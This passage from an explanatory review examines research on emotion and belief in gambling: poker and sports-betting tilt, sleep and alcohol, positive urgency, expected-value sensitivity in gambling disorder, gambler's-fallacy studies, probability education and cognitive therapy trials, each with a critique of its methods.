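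People who chose their own bets were reluctant to bet against England, but betting on England did not make them happier when it won. When England lost, their happiness fell sharply, as it did for people assigned by the coin to bet on England. People with money on the opponent had more stable happiness. The researchers conclude that supporters overestimate how bad it feels to bet against their team and underestimate how bad it feels to lose both the match and the money. The study was small, though, and people whose bets were decided by the coin had no reason to feel disloyal. Those who chose to bet against England may already have cared less about the team.

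## What gamblers report, and what treatment shows

England supporters wrongly predicted how their bets would make them feel, so gamblers may not be reliable judges of their own emotions. But betting records don't include feelings, so a researcher who wants to know why someone kept betting usually has to ask. Poker players have given some of the most detailed answers, partly because they have their own word, "tilt", for playing badly while upset.

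### Tilt in poker

*Playing for keeps or just playing with emotion?* traces the word "tilt" to pinball, where a frustrated player who shook the machine would see the word appear and lose the game. In *Tilt in Online Poker*, Moreau, Chauchard and colleagues (2020) describe tilt as an episode in which a player can no longer control their game with rational decisions. It can follow a sudden, very unlikely loss (a "bad beat" to players) or a long series of small losses. Tiredness can also bring it on.

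Anger can do more damage at poker than at roulette. An angry roulette player loses more on average only by betting more, but a poker player can also lose more by making bad decisions. Suppose the pot holds $150, a player must pay $50 to stay in, and no more betting will follow. If the player has a 20% chance of winning, the expected value of paying is (0.2 × $150) − (0.8 × $50), or −$10. Folding costs nothing more, so a player who pays out of anger loses $10 on average by doing so.

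In *New Perspectives on Emotional Processes and Decision Making*, Palomäki (2013) studied tilt after suffering from it himself. He had played over two million hands online and was ahead overall, but had sometimes lost more than €1,000 in one session while furious about his luck. He and his colleagues analysed 60 players' stories about big losses. The players often described disbelief, then a feeling that the loss was unfair, then an attempt to win back money they felt was rightfully theirs. Afterwards, some slept badly and kept thinking about what they had lost.

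A belief about chance may be part of this anger. A player with an 80% chance of winning a hand should expect to lose it one time in five, and someone who sees that loss as an injustice seems to think they were owed the win. Moreau et al. (2022) include thoughts such as "my turn will come" in their definition of tilt. That thought is very close to the gambler's fallacy, so a high tilt score doesn't reflect emotion alone.

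In a survey of 417 players, Palomäki found that experienced players reported more severe tilt than beginners, although they seemed to take losing more calmly. One explanation is that they play more. A beginner who tilts once every 500 hands and plays 1,000 hands a month will tilt twice a month, while an expert who tilts once every 2,000 hands but plays 20,000 a month will tilt ten times.

Palomäki also measured how much 29 players sweated during a computer poker game. They sweated least before folding, more before matching a bet and most before betting or raising. Arousal therefore comes before ordinary bets too, so it does not by itself mean that a player is on tilt.

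Moreau and colleagues surveyed 291 online players in France and Quebec about tilt, mistaken beliefs, anxiety, depression and impulsivity. How often players tilted was the best predictor of their gambling problems, followed by mistaken beliefs. But tilt and mistaken beliefs were strongly correlated (0.60), so the survey can't cleanly separate emotion from belief. The tilt and problem gambling questionnaires also overlap, because both include trying to win back losses. A player who often does this will score higher on both, so the scores will be correlated even if neither problem causes the other.

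### Sports bettors who tilt

Torrance, Roderique-Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualising emotional and cognitive dysregulation amongst sports bettors*, looked for tilt outside poker. They surveyed 225 British sports bettors online and measured tilt in two ways. First they described it and asked how many times people had experienced it in the past six months. Later they asked nine questions about its signs, such as frustration, anger and loss of control, without using the word "tilt". They then used a statistical procedure to sort people into three groups by how similar their answers were.

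| | "Conscious tilters" | "Unconscious tilters" | "Non-tilters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24 | 71 | 130 |
| Signs of tilt (0 to 36) | 15.8 | 11.3 | 3.0 |
| Own estimate of how often they tilt (0 to 6) | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Problem gambling score (0 to 27) | 9.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Impulsivity (20 to 80) | 48.0 | 43.5 | 39.6 |

The conscious tilters' average problem gambling score was at least 8, which indicates a serious problem. These 24 people knew that they tilted and did it anyway, which fits the idea that feelings can make people act against their own judgment. However, someone who recognises tilt the next morning may not have recognised it during the match.

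The label "unconscious" is harder to justify. Torrance and colleagues gave it to the 71 people because they showed many signs of tilt but said they seldom tilted. One of the nine questions about these signs asked about frustration over bad luck, poor refereeing or the team's performance. A bettor who shouts at the referee every week but never changes his bets would score for frustration and could truthfully say he doesn't tilt. The question about how often people tilted also covered only six months, while the nine questions didn't specify a period.

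Among people who bet during matches, both tilting groups used instant deposits more. Angry bettors might need these deposits to keep chasing losses, but anyone who bets and loses more also has to add money more often. Torrance and colleagues recruited partly through a problem gambling forum and relied on people's memories, so the group sizes are weak evidence of how common each group is among bettors in general.

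### Sleep, alcohol and recorded hands

Asking players the next day should reduce memory errors. In *Sleep or Play Online Poker?* (2021), Hamel, Bastien and colleagues followed 23 regular online players for about four weeks. Each morning, the players reported how they had slept, whether they had drunk alcohol and, if they had played, how much they had tilted. Nineteen also supplied computer records of their hands, which showed how much they had won or lost.

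About a fifth of the sessions ended at least 16 hours after the player woke up, which the researchers counted as playing while sleep-deprived. Players reported more emotional tilt on those days. The typical score was about 3.2 out of 48, against 2.3 on other days, after converting back from the researchers' logarithms. Alcohol made a similar difference, 3.4 against 2.5. Players did not report significantly more of the mental signs of tilt, such as poor concentration, when short of sleep.

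The records show that players also did worse in the late sessions, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and played more hands. Lack of sleep may have made them irritable and careless. But the sessions were classed as sleep-deprived because they ended late, and a player who is losing may stay up to win the money back. In that case, the losses and the chasing would have caused the lack of sleep.

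Hamel and colleagues did not test whether players lost more in sessions where they reported more tilt, although they had data on both for most players. Finding that they did would still have left some doubt, because the players knew their results when they filled in the questionnaire. Someone who has lost $200 may remember being angrier than someone who played the same way and won.

Account records can support gamblers' general reports of trouble, as they did for the customers with the sawtooth betting pattern, but reports about a feeling at a particular moment are harder to check. A website could ask players how they feel during a session, before they know how it will end, and compare their answers with their next few bets.

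### Acting rashly when happy

Most research on emotion and problem gambling has concentrated on bad feelings, like those that start tilt. *The Role of Positive Emotions and Positive Urgency in Gambling* (Serafim, Morda and Gill, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of good feelings, covering 19,532 people. All seven studies that measured positive urgency, the tendency to act rashly when very happy or excited, linked it to problem gambling.

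In another study, 61% of 31 regular gamblers in Belgium reported excitement before gambling, but only 6% did afterwards. Joy was more common afterwards (65%) than before (39%). Participants also said pleasant feelings helped set off their craving to gamble. In an Australian study, a quarter of the gamblers said they had less control when they were excited. Pleasant feelings, as well as distress, can therefore lead to harmful gambling, and a gambler who raises the stakes after a win may be carried away by a good mood.

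Enjoying gambling is not a bad sign in itself. Among 7,517 American college athletes, those who expected more fun from gambling had fewer problems. Several studies distinguish harmonious passion, which is freely chosen enjoyment, from obsessive passion, which is a felt pressure to play. Among poker players, only obsessive passion predicted who would be at risk a year later. This result is less informative than it sounds, because feeling unable to resist gambling is already close to having a gambling problem.

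All 18 studies relied on questionnaires, 16 questioned people only once, and Serafim and colleagues did not assess the studies' quality. People who have lost a lot of money may describe themselves as rash because of those losses. Positive urgency is also a general trait, so a high score does not show that someone was happy when they placed a particular bet.

A survey of poker players by Moreau and colleagues, which is not among the seven studies, found no significant difference in positive urgency between people with and without gambling problems. This may be because poker rewards self-control, but the evidence is still more mixed than the agreement among the seven studies suggests.

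### Expected value in gambling disorder

Researchers can study how people use the odds by having them choose between gambles rather than fill in questionnaires about themselves. *Gambling disorder is associated with reduced sensitivity to expected value* (Limbrick-Oldfield, Cherkasova and colleagues, 2020) compared 48 people with gambling disorder, most of whom were not in treatment, with 35 people who had no gambling problem. In each round, participants chose between a likelier small prize and a less likely large one. Pie charts showed the chances, and pictures of coins showed the prizes. Each of the ten pairs of gambles came up ten times. In a second version, participants chose between possible losses. They received a bonus based on their results.

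One pair offered a 60% chance of one coin, with an expected value of 0.6 coins, or a 40% chance of four coins, worth 1.6. The researchers summarised each pair as

ratio = (EV of the likelier prize − EV of the less likely prize) / average of the two EVs,

where EV is expected value. For this pair, the ratio is (0.6 − 1.6)/1.1, or about −0.91. They then estimated how quickly people switched to the likelier prize as the ratio rose. When the ratio goes from 0 to 1, the likelier prize goes from being worth the same as the other to being worth three times as much. The odds of choosing it rose about 27-fold in the comparison group but only about 14-fold in people with gambling disorder.

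The table uses the researchers' estimates to work out roughly how often a typical member of each group would choose the likelier prize.

| Choice | Comparison group | People with gambling disorder |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 1 coin or 40% chance of 4 coins (the second is worth more) | 24% | 21% |
| Two gambles with the same expected value | 86% | 74% |
| 80% chance of 2 coins or 20% chance of 3 coins (the first is worth more) | 99% | 97% |

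The groups differed most when the two gambles had equal expected value. People without a gambling problem strongly preferred the more likely prize, while people with gambling disorder were more willing to try for the larger one. When one gamble was clearly better, both groups usually chose it. The median person with gambling disorder chose the better gamble 63% of the time, compared with 70% in the comparison group. When the gambles involved losses, the figures were 68% and 81%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the groups finished with similar numbers of coins. People with gambling disorder responded less to expected value in the loss version, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for alcohol, drugs, smoking and distress.

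The last result affected the two groups differently in the version with prizes. People with gambling disorder responded less to expected value after a round that paid nothing than after a win, although the rounds were independent. Frustration could cause this, as could a belief that the last result helps predict the next. Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues did not ask about feelings during the game, but they found that people with stronger mistaken beliefs about gambling responded less to expected value, even after allowing for the severity of their gambling problem. People with gambling disorder did not answer faster than the others, which counts against haste as an explanation.

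Other studies point in a similar direction. Wiehler and Peters found that people with gambling disorder take less account of the value of their options when they have to learn that value from rewards. *Efficacy of Pharmacological Interventions in Targeting Decision-Making Impairments* describes an analysis of 12 samples in which, as a prize became less likely, it lost less of its appeal for gamblers than for other people. The difference was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, but such a preference would make a long shot tempting to someone who knows the odds.

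Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Loss Sensitivity during Risky Decision-Making among Individuals with Gambling Disorder*, studied 100 people with the disorder and 59 without it. Participants earned money by pumping up a simulated balloon and lost that money if it burst. In the researchers' model, people with gambling disorder were more averse to losses, but their sensitivity to losses fell faster as the losses grew. As in prospect theory, someone already far behind would mind a further loss less, which could encourage them to chase losses whether or not they are angry.

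### Whether gamblers misunderstand the odds

People with gambling problems agree much more than others with statements such as "losses when gambling are bound to be followed by a series of wins". If they believe this because they reason poorly about probability, better reasoners should believe it less. Muela, Navas and Perales tested this with 77 Spanish patients and 58 people who gambled without problems (*Gambling-Specific Cognitions Are Not Associated With Either Abstract or Probabilistic Reasoning*, 2021).

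Participants completed a test of abstract patterns and four questions about probability. One question asked how often a five-sided die would show an odd number in 50 throws (the answer is 30). The patients did worse on both tests, averaging 0.8 correct answers on probability compared with 1.3 for the others. They also held much stronger mistaken beliefs. On a scale from 1 to 7, their belief that they could predict results averaged 3.75, compared with 1.48 for the others.

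But within each group, people who reasoned better did not have fewer mistaken beliefs. Among patients, the correlation between abstract reasoning and the belief that they could predict results was zero, and the data were about seven times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was one. Among people without gambling problems, those who did better on probability expected slightly more from gambling. An earlier study that Muela and colleagues review found that problem gamblers knew the odds about as well as other people but were more prone to mistaken beliefs.

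Muela and colleagues suggest that the beliefs come from motivated reasoning, in which a feeling or a wish leads people to believe what makes their gambling easier to justify. But they did not measure anyone's motives, and poor reasoning is not the only other explanation. Rabin's and Dorst's theories both explain how capable people could come to expect a reversal, and Xue's more able students showed the gambler's fallacy slightly more often. The probability test was also so hard that most people got no more than one or two questions right, which makes a relationship hard to detect.

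Another possibility is that gamblers know the odds but stop using that knowledge while they play. Muela and colleagues call this cognitive switching and compare it with tilt. If they are right, a questionnaire completed in a quiet clinic could miss the person's state of mind while betting.

People may also learn their beliefs from those around them. In the coin-tossing experiment by Ji and colleagues, 41 Canadians of European descent and 40 Asian students in Canada imagined or experienced streaks of right and wrong guesses and predicted whether they would win the next toss.

 

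| After a streak of | Euro-Canadians who predicted a win | Asian participants who predicted a win |
|---|---|---|
| Three losses | 51% | 70% |
| Six losses | 32% | 53% |
| Three wins | 63% | 50% |
| Six wins | 71% | 60% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that the Asian participants were more prone to the gambler's fallacy. After three losses, they leaned towards expecting a win. But after six losses or three wins they were split almost evenly, as people who think the toss is fair would be, while most Euro-Canadians expected the streak to continue. The difference between the groups therefore comes at least as much from the Euro-Canadians' belief in streaks as from the Asian participants' gambler's fallacy.

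In a second study, about a basketball player who had missed 15 shots in a row, 21% of Chinese participants and 8% of Euro-Canadians predicted that the next shot would go in. Ji and colleagues attribute both results to a Chinese tendency to expect change and a Western tendency to expect trends to continue. Even if they are wrong about the cause, a passing mood is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

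### Teaching probability

If a mistaken belief makes people gamble, correcting it should make them gamble less. Muela and colleagues mention a programme that taught adolescents about probability and superstition and reduced their mistaken beliefs about gambling. Teaching can therefore change people's beliefs, but separate evidence is needed to show that it also reduces betting.

In 2006, Robert Williams and Dennis Connolly published a direct test of whether teaching probability to Canadian university students changes how they gamble. They taught probability to 198 students using examples from gambling. Another 134 had ordinary lessons on probability, and 138 had none. Six months later, the students who had learned from gambling examples were better at calculating odds and resisting gambling fallacies, but they did not gamble less.

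This suggests that false beliefs about chance were not the main reason these students gambled. Many may have gambled small amounts for fun. A student who stakes $20 a month at double-zero roulette loses about $1 a month on average, and learning this would not give them a reason to stop. The gambler's fallacy may also have affected which bets they chose more than how much they staked, so they could have stopped believing it without gambling less.

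The result is less informative about people with serious gambling problems, who hold these beliefs more strongly and have more to lose. It also doesn't rule out that these beliefs matter during play, because students who answer correctly in a classroom may lapse at a casino, like Suzie in the philosophers' example.

### Cognitive therapy

Cognitive therapists try to correct the mistaken beliefs of gamblers who want to stop. In a 2001 trial, Robert Ladouceur and colleagues randomly assigned people with a serious gambling problem to cognitive therapy or a waiting list. The therapists worked first on mistaken ideas about randomness and then on avoiding relapse. The treated people improved much more than those on the waiting list, both in their beliefs about controlling the game and in how often they gambled, and they kept these gains for a year.

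Beliefs and gambling changed together, so the trial doesn't show that one caused the other. The people in treatment also learned how to avoid relapse and had a therapist's attention, while those on the waiting list had neither. Someone who has stopped gambling for another reason may find it easier to admit that the wins were luck.

It is more informative to compare cognitive therapy with therapies that do not focus on beliefs. In 2009, Tony Toneatto and a colleague compared it with behavioural therapy, motivational therapy and a single short session. They found no clear difference in how much people gambled afterwards. Correcting beliefs may therefore be one way to help, but it does not seem to be necessary. However, the trial had only about 100 people in four groups, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for one of the treatments.

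Muela and colleagues say that cognitive therapy has a well-established but modest benefit, and that problem gamblers often argue against evidence that contradicts their beliefs. They recommend helping gamblers see how their motives and feelings shape what they believe. Suppose a man who is $300 down tells himself that a win is due. A therapist may convince him that it isn't, but he may still bet again because he wants the money back or can't bear to leave as a loser. To find out which of these matters, researchers would need to measure beliefs, mood and betting every week during treatment and see which changes first.
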